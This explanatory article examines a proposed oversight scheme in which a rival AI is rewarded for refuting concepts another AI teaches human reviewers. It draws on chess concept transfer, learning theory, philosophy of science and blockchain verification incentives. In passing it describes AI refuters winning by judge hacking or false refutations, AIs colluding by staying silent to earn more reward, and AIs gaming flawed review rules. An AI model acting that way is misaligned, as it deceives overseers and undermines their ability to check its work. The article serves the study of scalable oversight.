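# Rival AI teachers rewarded for refuting a concept another AI has taught

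## What is a taught concept, and what would a rival teacher be rewarded for?

A taught concept is a rule or distinction that an AI system explains to people who did not have it before, and that they then use to sort cases or predict outcomes. The AI is called the teacher, and the learner is usually a person, though some experiments use a weaker AI model instead. A proposed safeguard adds a rival AI, the refuter, which is rewarded for showing that the taught concept is wrong. The proposal comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It addresses the worry that an almost correct concept can pass every ordinary test, and that the people who learned it may have nothing else to check it against.

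An AI may propose a plan that depends on a pattern no reviewer has a name for. The reviewers can approve the plan on trust, or reject it and lose any benefit it would have brought. If the AI can first teach them the pattern, they have some chance of judging the plan themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar case for scientific discovery, arguing that people should not have to accept an AI's findings on authority. Its standard is "ultra-strong" machine learning, which requires that a system's teaching measurably improve what people can do. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a rule-learning program had found.

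### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach human experts concepts found only in a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human knowledge of strategy, and plays at a superhuman level. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether the program had learned concepts that humans lacked and whether the best human players could learn them.

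They began by digging candidate concepts out of the network. Faced with a position, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and settles on one line of play. The researchers set that line beside a worse line from the same tree. Each position along a line produces a pattern of activity inside the network, a long list of numbers written $z$, and they looked for a second list of numbers, $v$, that solves

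$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same depth in the worse line. The inequality requires that, at every step, the chosen line has at least as much of what $v$ represents as the worse line does. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ pushes most of its entries to zero, so only a few define the concept. An all-zero $v$ would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Where a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. To favour knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

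Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero, taken from a stage of training when it chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the snapshot on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if the snapshot improved on the positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked the rest for novelty by comparing how well they could reconstruct each $v$ from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games and from its activity on human games. They kept only the concepts they could consistently reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

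The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained anything in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provokes a black pawn into attacking it, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance exposes the black king. White can later give up the queen for a lasting advantage, whereas without the pawn's advance White is lost.

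| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. (The journal prints the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this only a proof of concept. Puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may have learned to look for stranger moves in general. No comparison group took the second set of puzzles without the teaching, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

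An answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with their teacher. This matters more than the sample size when judging whether a taught concept is *right*.

In chess that is tolerable, because people have other grounds for believing the teacher. They can play out a disputed position repeatedly and see who wins. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes vetting the puzzles by self-play and looking for stable evaluations. It also records a grandmaster who disputed one of AlphaZero's moves as wrong in practice, and a dispute like that can be tested by playing the position out. Many plans can't be tested this way. A ten-year infrastructure programme runs once, and its results arrive late and are mixed up with the effects of everything else that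 happened in those ten years.

Later proposals for teaching people machine concepts use the same kind of score. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a language model gives a person examples of a superhuman chess concept and makes up quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. The final score depends on how well the person predicts the machine's label for a new position. That test is sensible for someone trying to understand the machine, but wrong for a reviewer who wants to know whether a plan will work. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for such concepts. New words would also help a refuter, because a teacher who conveys a concept only through examples, as in the chess study, gives an opponent no definite statement to contradict.

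### A rule that is right 98% of the time

In an invented example, an AI teaches reviewers in a planning office to recognise "reserve-dependent plans", meaning plans that work only while some unused reserve remains. Its rule is to remove a plan's reserves one at a time. If the plan fails with any one of them gone, it is reserve-dependent; otherwise it is not.

The rule gives the right answer on 98% of the plans that reach the office. The other 2% contain two reserves that cover for each other and fail together. For example, a hospital's emergency plan might have a standby generator in the basement and a second one on call from a contractor, both supplied with fuel from the same depot. If you strike out either generator, the other takes over, so the plan passes the rule. But if the depot floods, both fail. The hospital plan is a counterexample, a specific case on which the taught concept gives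 the wrong answer. The flaw behind it is a subtle error, meaning one that leaves the concept right on most ordinary cases and wrong on a small or unusual class of them.

If the teacher supplies the answer key, a reviewer who has learned the rule perfectly scores 100% on a test of any length. If the examiners instead have ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of anyone with a part in the scheme, the same reviewer scores 98% on average, which most examiners would call excellent. A short test may not reveal the error, because the chance that 50 randomly chosen plans include none that the rule gets wrong is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. It takes 149 plans to bring that chance below 5%.

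The 2% error rate also makes the rule look better than it is, because all its mistakes are wrongly approved plans. If the office rejects 60 of every 100 plans, the two bad ones are among the 40 it approves, so 5% of approved plans are bad. An AI rewarded for writing plans that pass review could raise that share further without intending to deceive, because the rule approves plans of this kind.

### Why a confident learner is weak evidence

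*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback that a language model gave on statistics exams, suggests why learners might not notice when they are taught something wrong. Some of the model's errors were easy to spot, such as marking an answer wrong because the student had written 0.30€ instead of 30 cents. Others were wrong explanations in convincing prose, and the paper warns that these "silently" put incorrect concepts into students' minds.

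Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how often learners catch a teaching chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and planted errors in it, which they could then count. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the university's account of the work, the 177 participants had an online textbook, search engines, and a button for reporting problems, with a small cash bonus for using the button. They still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who met the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

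Some participants said they verified an answer only when it clashed with what they already knew. That habit is useless for a new concept, because the learner has no earlier knowledge for it to clash with. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, and people who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), attributes the missed errors to overtrust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. The participants were novices in a subject with textbooks. Professional reviewers of a new concept would presumably be warier, but they would have no textbook to check it against.

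However, *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) found that learners rated a maths tutor's feedback as less useful when it contained more errors. It was a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 252 learners to four conditions, which is a stronger design than the chatbot study's. So learners' opinions do provide some information when mistakes are frequent, but they would provide much less about the reserve rule, which gives a reviewer 49 sound answers for every bad one.

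### Who sees what, and who gets paid

If neither scores nor confidence will reveal the flaw, someone has to look for it, and the proposal is to reward an AI for doing so. The reward is usually a number that the training process adjusts the system to increase. The scheme has four roles, though one person may fill two of them. The details below vary with the design.

| Party | What it sees | What it is paid for |
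|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The concept and its own grounds for it | The learner's later scores, or the concept surviving attack |
| Learner | The explanation, worked examples and practice cases | Accurate judgements, so far as anyone can score them |
| Refuter | The concept as taught, often with the teaching material | A refutation that the judge accepts |
| Judge | The concept, the attack and perhaps the teacher's reply | Correct verdicts if ground truth exists; otherwise a flat fee or nothing |

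In the planning office, the refuter would study the one-at-a-time rule, come up with the hospital and its two generators, and explain that both generators depend on one depot. The refuter would be rewarded if the judge decided that the rule fails there.

The refuter's reward depends on the judge's verdict, which can be mistaken. A refuter can earn just as much reward from a false refutation, an attack that the judge accepts although the concept was right on the point at issue. Winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses in this way is called judge hacking. The risk is greater when the judge is also the learner, because the learner must decide whether the teacher was wrong using ideas the teacher has just taught. This will often happen, since few other people will understand the concept. A refuter may also fail to point out a real error, either because it misses the same errors as the teacher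 or because staying silent earns both AIs more reward, which would be collusion.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a simple reward rule. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. A model called Alice solves mathematics problems and receives a reward $r$ from a judge. A critic called Bob argues against Alice's solution and receives $1 - r$, so if Alice gets 0.8, Bob gets 0.2. Because Bob's reward rises only when Alice's falls, Bob gains nothing by agreeing that Alice is right.

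Bob and Alice's game differs greatly from the planning office case because nobody in it learns a concept. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the whole arrangement, in which one AI teaches people a new concept, a second AI is rewarded for refuting it, and the organisers know where the concept fails and can count what the refuter finds. The evidence has to come from studies of its parts. The AlphaZero study has a teacher, learners and a test, but no refuter and no known flaw in the teaching. The statistics chatbot study had planted errors but no rival. Experiments with AI critics include a refuter, sometimes a trained one, but it criticises an answer or a piece of code that no one had to learn from. Debate experiments, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, are closer to the proposed contest. Other work measures how often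 different models make the same mistakes, or whether they will cover for one another. Nobody seems to have directly tested the hardest part of the proposal, which is a judge who learned the disputed idea from one of the contestants.

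## What counts as a refutation when nobody can look up the answer?

A taught concept sorts cases, so one can write it as a function. Let $X$ be the set of all cases, $c$ the true rule and $h$ the rule that the teacher has taught. Both rules give a verdict on every case in $X$. A counterexample is a case $x$ for which

$$h(x) \neq c(x)$$

and the error region of $h$ is the set of all such cases. In the planning office, the hospital whose two generators share a fuel depot lies in the error region, because $h$ clears the plan and $c$ does not.

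A refuter who presents a case $x$ therefore has to establish both $h(x)$ and $c(x)$. The judge can work out $h(x)$ by applying the taught rule, if the teacher stated it precisely enough. Establishing $c(x)$ is harder, because the scheme is meant for situations in which nobody can look $c$ up.

### Angluin's equivalence queries

The standard mathematical model of learning from counterexamples assumes that somebody can look up the answer. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) describes a learner who tries to identify an unknown concept by proposing rules one at a time. Angluin calls each proposal an equivalence query. If the rule agrees with the concept on every case, the answer is yes and the learning ends. If not, the learner is told no and given one case where the rule and the concept disagree, then revises the rule and asks again.

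She uses poker as an example. The learner has to discover when one hand beats another, and proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because the rule predicts a win and the hand loses. A hand whose highest card is a queen against one whose highest card is a jack is also a counterexample, because it wins although the rule predicts that it won't.

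The model assumes that whoever answers knows the concept, says yes only when the rule is exactly right, and never offers a false counterexample. With a refuter in the teaching scheme, none of this is guaranteed. It may stay silent only because it failed to find a counterexample, and the case it offers may be one that the taught rule gets right. Angluin saw part of this problem, and warned that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly.

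More recent work loosens the model. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, allow the other party to accept a rule that is merely good enough. They also study "bandit feedback", in which the learner hears that its verdict on a case is wrong but not what the right verdict is. With two possible verdicts this makes no difference, because ruling out "not reserve-dependent" leaves only "reserve-dependent". With $k$ possible verdicts it can be expensive. If $d$ measures how many mistakes a class of rules can force on a learner, the number of rounds grows from the order of $d$ to the order of $d \cdot k \log k$. (Both results require the counterexample to depend only on where the proposed rule and the true one differ, and not on which of them is the true one.)

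How much a learner gains from a counterexample also depends on who picks it. Suppose that exactly one of 100 components is faulty, and that each candidate rule names one component as the faulty one. A wrong guess differs from the truth on two components, the guessed one and the faulty one. An unhelpful opponent can always point to the guessed one, which shows only that it is sound, so the learner may need 99 rounds. An opponent who picked between the two at random would reveal the faulty one half the time. At the helpful extreme, *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, by Kumar, Chen and Singla, studies a party that picks the counterexample most useful to the learner. A refuter rewarded only for winning has no reason to be that helpful, so the reviewers may learn from a successful refutation that their concept is wrong without learning much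 about how to fix it.

### Random tests and directed search

Angluin's practical substitute for an all-knowing respondent is random testing. The learner draws $q$ cases at random, each with its correct answer, and accepts the rule if it gets them all right. If the rule is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases, the chance that it passes is $(1-\varepsilon)^q$.

| Random cases tested | Chance of missing a 2% error region | Chance of missing a 0.1% error region |
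|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 150 | 5% | 86% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 5% |

Revisions make the test more expensive. A teacher who may try again after every failure will sooner or later get a bad rule past a fixed test by luck. Angluin therefore lengthens the test for each new proposal. To keep the overall risk of accepting a rule with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more below $\delta$, the $i$-th proposal has to pass

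$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random cases, rounded up. For a 2% error rate and a 5% risk, that means 185 cases for the original rule, 220 for its replacement, and about 35 more for every revision after that.

All of those cases need correct answers, which the planning office lacks, but a refuter needs a correct answer for only one case. It can read the rule, notice that no step tests two reserves failing together, and look for pairs with something in common. A plan with ten reserves has only 45 pairs. If one in five of the refuter's candidates lay in the error region, instead of one in fifty, 14 candidates would bring the chance of missing it below 5%, compared with 149 for random testing.

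A directed search loses its advantage if the refuter looks in the wrong place. A refuter that never considers fuel supplies can check a thousand plans without reaching the error region, whereas the guarantee from random testing holds whether or not anyone has thought of the flaw. A directed search also doesn't show how common the error is, so an office that wants to know its error rate still needs a random sample.

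### When can the judge settle the case?

Some counterexamples are hard to find but easy to check. To confirm the hospital case, a reviewer reads two fuel contracts and sees that both name the same depot. The reviewer already knows that a hospital can't run without power, and none of this depends on the new concept. A judge can also settle a case by calculation or by looking up the recorded outcome of an old plan.

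In other cases the parties agree on every fact and still dispute the verdict. Suppose the refuter objects that both generators need the same small team of engineers, who might all fall ill at once. The teacher replies that no plan would meet so strict a standard. They disagree about what "reserve-dependent" ought to mean, and reading contracts won't resolve that.

An observation both sides accept can also mislead a judge. If the earth circles the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, and detected it only in 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments. A judge in 1600 who accepted the missing shift as a refutation of Copernicus would have been wrong. So a judge needs the option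 of leaving a case open instead of ruling for the refuter or the teacher.

### Attacks that need no counterexample

A refuter can also attack the concept without claiming to know the right answer to any particular case, which changes what the judge has to check.

| Attack | What the judge can settle unaided | What stays in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the concept yields two verdicts on one case | Whether both verdicts follow from the concept as taught | Which verdict is right |
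| Simpler rival: a plainer rule fits the same cases | Whether the two rules agree on those cases | Which rule is right where they part, and sometimes which is simpler |
| No added value: people judge no differently after the teaching | Whether taught and untaught people give the same verdicts | Whose verdicts are better, if they differ |

Contradictions are the easiest refutations to judge. The reserve rule contains one, because it never defines what counts as a single reserve. The hospital's plan is reserve-dependent if its generators count together as "backup power", since removing them all leaves the hospital dark, but not if each generator counts separately. A reviewer can see this without knowing anything about depots. The teacher can remove the contradiction by stipulating that every machine counts separately, but the rule is then consistent and wrong about the hospital. A contradiction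 also doesn't always justify throwing a concept away. Lakatos, the philosopher of science who is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thought Niels Bohr was right to continue with a theory of the atom whose central assumptions contradicted one another.

Research on saliency maps shows that a simpler rival can expose an explanation that looks right for reasons unrelated to what it explains. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a neural network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers scrambled the network's parameters. In many cases, an ordinary edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, gave very similar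 pictures. People found the maps convincing because edges catch the human eye. The experiment is only a loose match for the teaching scheme, since each map explains one decision instead of teaching a general rule, and human researchers did the refuting.

But the same attack can also defeat a correct concept. The flawed reserve rule is simpler than the correct one, and the two will often agree on every plan in a short random test. A refuter could then present the flawed rule as a simpler rival that fits all the evidence, and a judge that prefers simpler rules would choose it over the correct one. A rival should win only after someone has searched for cases where the two rules differ and determined the correct answer for a few of them.

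To show that a concept adds nothing, the refuter needs to compare people who learned it with people who did not. In studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite, saliency maps did little or nothing to help people predict what a network would do. If taught and untaught reviewers reach the same verdicts, the judge can uphold this attack without knowing the correct answers, but if the verdicts differ, the judge needs those answers to tell whether the teaching helped or hurt. Even a successful attack shows only that the teaching was useless to these learners, so the concept may still be true.

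### How a teacher can answer a counterexample

A teacher whose rule comes under attack can defend it in several ways, some of which change what the rule is about. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, set them out in an imaginary classroom dialogue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler's formula is the claim that a polyhedron's numbers of vertices ($V$), edges ($E$) and faces ($F$) satisfy $V - E + F = 2$. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. The instructor offers a proof that involves removing one face, stretching the remaining surface flat, dividing it into triangles with diagonals, and taking the triangles away one at a time while keeping count.

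One pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it, for which the sum is 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and this is two. When the class finds two pyramids joined along an edge, with a sum of 3, Delta adds a clause to the definition to exclude those too. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A pupil mocks it by proposing to define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would make the formula true by definition and therefore uninformative. In the planning office, a teacher would be monster-barring if it insisted that a plan with a shared fuel depot has no "real" reserves and that the rule was never about such plans.

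A teacher can also keep the definition and reinterpret the case. In the second part of Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil takes a star-shaped solid that seems to have 12 star-shaped faces, which makes the sum −6, and counts the faces as 60 triangles instead, which makes it 2. The French mathematician Louis Poinsot reported in 1809 that some star-shaped solids break the formula, but in 1858 he declared that it holds for all of them, apparently because he had started counting triangles. A new way of counting is legitimate if it applies to every case, so a teacher who decides that the hospital's two generators are "really" one reserve has to count that way in every other plan too.

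Restricting the claim is more candid. A pupil called Beta concedes the exceptions and limits the formula to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure", then to convex polyhedra only. The instructor objects that a list of exceptions covers only those already found, and that restricting the formula to safe cases may exclude many others in which it holds. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled through it is excluded because it has a tunnel, yet it satisfies the formula, since $16 - 24 + 10 = 2$.

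The instructor looks for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. A picture frame, which has a sum of 0, breaks the opening step because it won't stretch flat when one face is removed. So he limits the formula to solids that will. A pupil answers with a small cube sitting on top of a larger one, which does stretch flat but has a sum of 3. It breaks the step that divides the faces into triangles, because the small cube leaves a ring-shaped face around its base, and a single diagonal across a ring doesn't cut it in two. The instructor adds a condition that rules out such faces. Each refutation exposes a particular assumption, which the new claim then states openly.

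Applying this method to the reserve rule reveals the hidden premise that no single mishap can take out two reserves. The repaired rule removes, one at a time, everything that any reserve depends on. It flags the hospital and also a waterworks with two pumps on one power line, a case nobody had mentioned.

A refuter may also find a flaw in the teacher's argument for a rule without showing that the rule is false. One pupil in Lakatos notices that taking a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube removes a face but no edge or vertex, which the proof assumed could not happen. The criticism of the proof is fair, but Euler's formula still holds for the cube. A judge should record whether the refuter has disproved the rule or only found a flaw in the teacher's argument for it.

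### Telling repair from evasion

In his later work on science, Lakatos proposed a standard that also applies to taught concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. The series is degenerating if it only explains away failures. Newton's theory counted as progressive because it predicted the return of Halley's comet.

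A judge could turn this into a procedure. Before the attack begins, the teacher commits to a written statement of the rule and its terms. The dialogue's instructor makes a similar demand, because a counterexample isn't objective criticism until both sides agree on what the words mean. After the attack, the teacher may submit a revised statement, and the judge checks whether a reviewer can apply the new wording without already knowing the right verdict. The mocking definition of a polyhedron fails this test, because a reviewer can only learn whether a solid qualifies by calculating the sum that the formula is supposed to predict.

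The refuter then looks for cases that the teacher did not see while revising and on which the old and new versions give different verdicts. If the new version is right about them, the teacher has repaired the concept. If the change affects only the case that prompted it, the teacher has dodged the refutation. An honest restriction will pass the wording test but make no new predictions. The judge can accept it as a smaller claim after noting how many cases the rule no longer covers.

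This still requires a few cases with known answers, though far fewer than a random test would. It also requires a deadline, which Lakatos never set. He held that a degenerating line of theories can recover later, so a judge who has to rule by a deadline will sometimes reject one that would have recovered.

### What surviving an attack proves

In Angluin's model, a yes proves that the rule is exactly right. A refuter's failure proves much less, and how much depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if there was an error to find. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the attack, that the concept is flawed, and $s$ the probability that the refuter would find a flaw and convince the judge. Ignoring false refutations, the probability that a surviving concept is flawed is

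$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 50% and the refuter catches 90% of flaws, survival lowers the probability of a flaw to 9%. If the refuter catches 10%, survival lowers it only to 47%, so the test is almost worthless.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal way to accumulate evidence from repeated tests. Its system, POPPER, uses one AI agent to design statistical tests of a hypothesis and another to run them on existing datasets. The name honours Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their conjectures, but the system tries to refute the *opposite* of the hypothesis it is examining. If the claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the null hypothesis is that it does not. The system treats the claim as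 validated when there is enough evidence against the null.

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts it into an e-value,

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

and multiplies the e-values from successive tests. It declares the hypothesis validated when the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the risk of false validation that the user will tolerate. The logic resembles that of a gambler reinvesting all of a one-pound stake. If the null is true, the average e-value is at most 1, so no bet has a favourable expectation, and the chance of ending with ten pounds or more is at most one in ten. The agents can therefore stop as soon as the product is high enough, without cheating.

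The ZAP70 run shows the arithmetic, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a threshold of 10. A test of protein interactions gave $p = 1$ and an e-value of 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave $p = 0.0088$, which is worth about 5.3 and raised the product to 2.67. One test produced no result. Another, on rare gene variants, gave $p = 0.00047$, worth about 23, and the product ended at 30.78. (Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61. The published figure fits if the failed test counted as a further 0.5.)

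The guarantee holds only if every test examines something that follows from the null hypothesis and the agent that designs the tests hasn't seen the data beforehand. POPPER therefore gives that agent only table headings and descriptions, and another model screens the proposed tests for relevance. To measure errors, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns in the datasets, which destroyed any real relationship, and counted how often POPPER still validated a hypothesis.

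| Test set | False validations (target 10%) | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench, published findings from six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The 10.3% is slightly over the target, although the researchers treat it as within the margin of error. Without the relevance screen, false validations rose to 34% and 30% on the two gene sets. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, falsely validated 78% of the shuffled interleukin-2 hypotheses, so the mathematics doesn't prevent false validations when an agent runs the tests badly. POPPER also left around four in ten true hypotheses unvalidated, within a limit of three or five tests each, so its failure to validate a hypothesis doesn't refute it.

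For a taught concept, the larger problem is the choice of null hypothesis. A rule that is right on 98% of plans is strongly related to the truth, so POPPER would correctly reject "no relation" without detecting the flaw that makes the rule wrong on the other 2%.

The method could be reversed to refute a rule, though Huang and colleagues did not run POPPER this way. The refuter would name a class of plans in advance, such as those whose reserves share a supplier, and the null hypothesis would be that the rule errs on at most 1% of that class. Someone would then draw plans at random from the class and multiply the running product by 50 for each error and by about 0.505 for each correct verdict. These factors keep the product's average at or below 1 if the null is true. Two errors in five plans would give a product of about 320, above the 100 needed to hold the risk of a false refutation to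 1%. This version would suit outcomes too noisy for a single counterexample to be decisive.

Either way, the method needs data that bear on the claim. The planning office would need records of past plans that list their reserves and suppliers and show which plans failed. Its old files may not mention suppliers, since nobody knew they mattered. If a plan runs only once, there is no sample to draw from, so there would be no e-values to multiply.

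## How should a bounty for counterexamples be set?

A refuter's failure to find a flaw is reassuring only if the refuter searched hard, and a refuter whose pay depends on results will search hard only if searching pays. Let $c$ be the cost of one search, $p$ the probability that the concept is flawed, and $q$ the probability that the search finds an existing flaw and convinces the judge of it. The refuter collects a bounty $B$ with probability $pq$, so its expected profit is $pqB - c$. It breaks even when

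$$B = \frac{c}{pq}$$

If 5% of concepts are flawed, a search finds half of the flaws, and each search costs $c = 10$, the refuter succeeds on one concept in 40 on average and needs a bounty of 400 to break even. For a company that runs an AI refuter, $c$ is mostly the price of computing. For a model in training, $c$ is the amount training deducts from its reward when its work is long or expensive.

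The planning office can use the same figure, 400, to decide whether to fund a search. If an undetected flaw would do less than 400 in damage, the search costs more than it saves on average. If the flaw would do far more damage, the office can afford to pay well above 400, and it has two reasons to do so.

A bounty that covers the cost of a thorough search may still lead a refuter to choose a quick one. Suppose 5% of taught concepts are flawed. A thorough search costs 10 and finds half of the flaws, while a quick search costs 1 and finds 10% of them. At a bounty of 400, the quick search earns an average profit of 1 and the thorough one only breaks even, so the refuter will choose the quick search. The two become equally profitable at a bounty of 450, where the thorough search's extra 2-percentage-point chance of winning covers its extra cost of 9.

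The other reason is that one search may not be enough. If the first search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw drops from 5% to 2.6%. A second refuter with the same 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists then needs a bounty of 780, and a third needs about 1,540. The subtle errors that matter most also have a low $q$, so a flat bounty per counterexample will tend to produce obvious ones.

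### The verifier's dilemma

An effective refuter can make its own searches unprofitable. At a bounty of 400, a thorough search covers its cost only if at least 5% of concepts are flawed. If the threat of refutation makes the teacher more careful and the flaw rate drops to 1%, each search loses 8 on average. The refuter then stops searching, the teacher has less reason to be careful, and flaws return. To keep the refuter searching at a 1% flaw rate, the office would have to raise the bounty to 2,000.

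*Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) named a related problem in cryptocurrencies the "verifier's dilemma". A cryptocurrency keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In Ethereum's original design, computers called miners raced to add the next batch of transactions, and the winner received new coins. The others were supposed to check the winner's batch, but Ethereum did not pay them for it (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*). Miners who checked a complicated batch fell behind in the next race, while those who skipped the check risked building on an invalid batch and losing their work.

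Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network. Miners got no pay for checking, whereas a refuter gets paid when it finds a counterexample. But a refuter that expects to find none has little more reason to check than the miners did.

### Planted errors

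In Truebit, a system designed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, a customer pays a stranger, the Solver, to run a long computation. Other strangers, the Verifiers, may challenge the answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying Verifiers a fee for checking, but a fee gives nobody a reason to check properly. A bounty for errors does, but only if Verifiers believe there are errors to find, so Truebit pays a bounty and makes sure that errors exist.

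The Solver prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and publishes a coded fingerprint of each so that it can't change them later. A random draw then decides which one the Solver must submit. About once in every thousand tasks, the draw picks the incorrect answer, which the paper calls a forced error. Verifiers must decide whether to challenge before they can learn the result of the draw. A Verifier who catches a forced error wins a jackpot, and the Solver then reveals the correct answer, so the customer still gets what they paid for.

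At one error per thousand tasks, a check that costs 10 needs a jackpot of 10,000, even if the check catches every error. A prize that large attracts cheats, and the Truebit paper calls forced errors the scheme's "Achilles' heel". For example, one person might challenge the same error under several names. Truebit therefore reduces the payment as the number of challengers grows. With $k$ challengers, each gets the full prize divided by $2^{k-1}$, so a person using two names earns the same total as with one, and a person using three earns a quarter less. An office that admits many copies of the same AI refuter would need a similar rule.

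The system is also expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would pay a verification tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the random errors and jackpots. Several Solvers would each submit an answer, and a dispute would begin if the answers differed. For taught concepts, this would mean hiring several teachers and comparing their rules, which works only if the teachers don't all make the same mistake.

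Suppose the planning office plants a flaw in a further 20% of the concepts it sends to the refuter. A quarter of all the concepts are then flawed, and the break-even bounty falls from 400 to 80.

| | No planted flaws | A further 20% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts with a flaw | 5% | 25% |
| Break-even bounty | 400 | 80 |
| Average payout per concept | 10 | 10 |
| Part of that payout for unplanted flaws | 10 | 2 |
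| Successes per 100 searches, on average | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Chance that 100 searches earn nothing | 8% | about 1 in 630,000 |

The office saves no money, because a search still costs an average of 10 per concept, and 8 of that 10 now goes to flaws the office already knew about. The refuter's pay is steadier, though. This matters to a small firm that can't survive a long losing run, and probably also to a model in training, which learns little from a reward it almost never receives.

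The office can also use planted flaws to estimate how good its refuter is. If the refuter finds 50 of 100 planted flaws, its detection rate is about 50%, give or take 10 percentage points. If it also finds 12 unplanted flaws in the same batch, it has probably missed about another 12. The office could not make either estimate from the refuter's successes alone. It can also use the detection rate to judge how reassuring it is when a concept survives.

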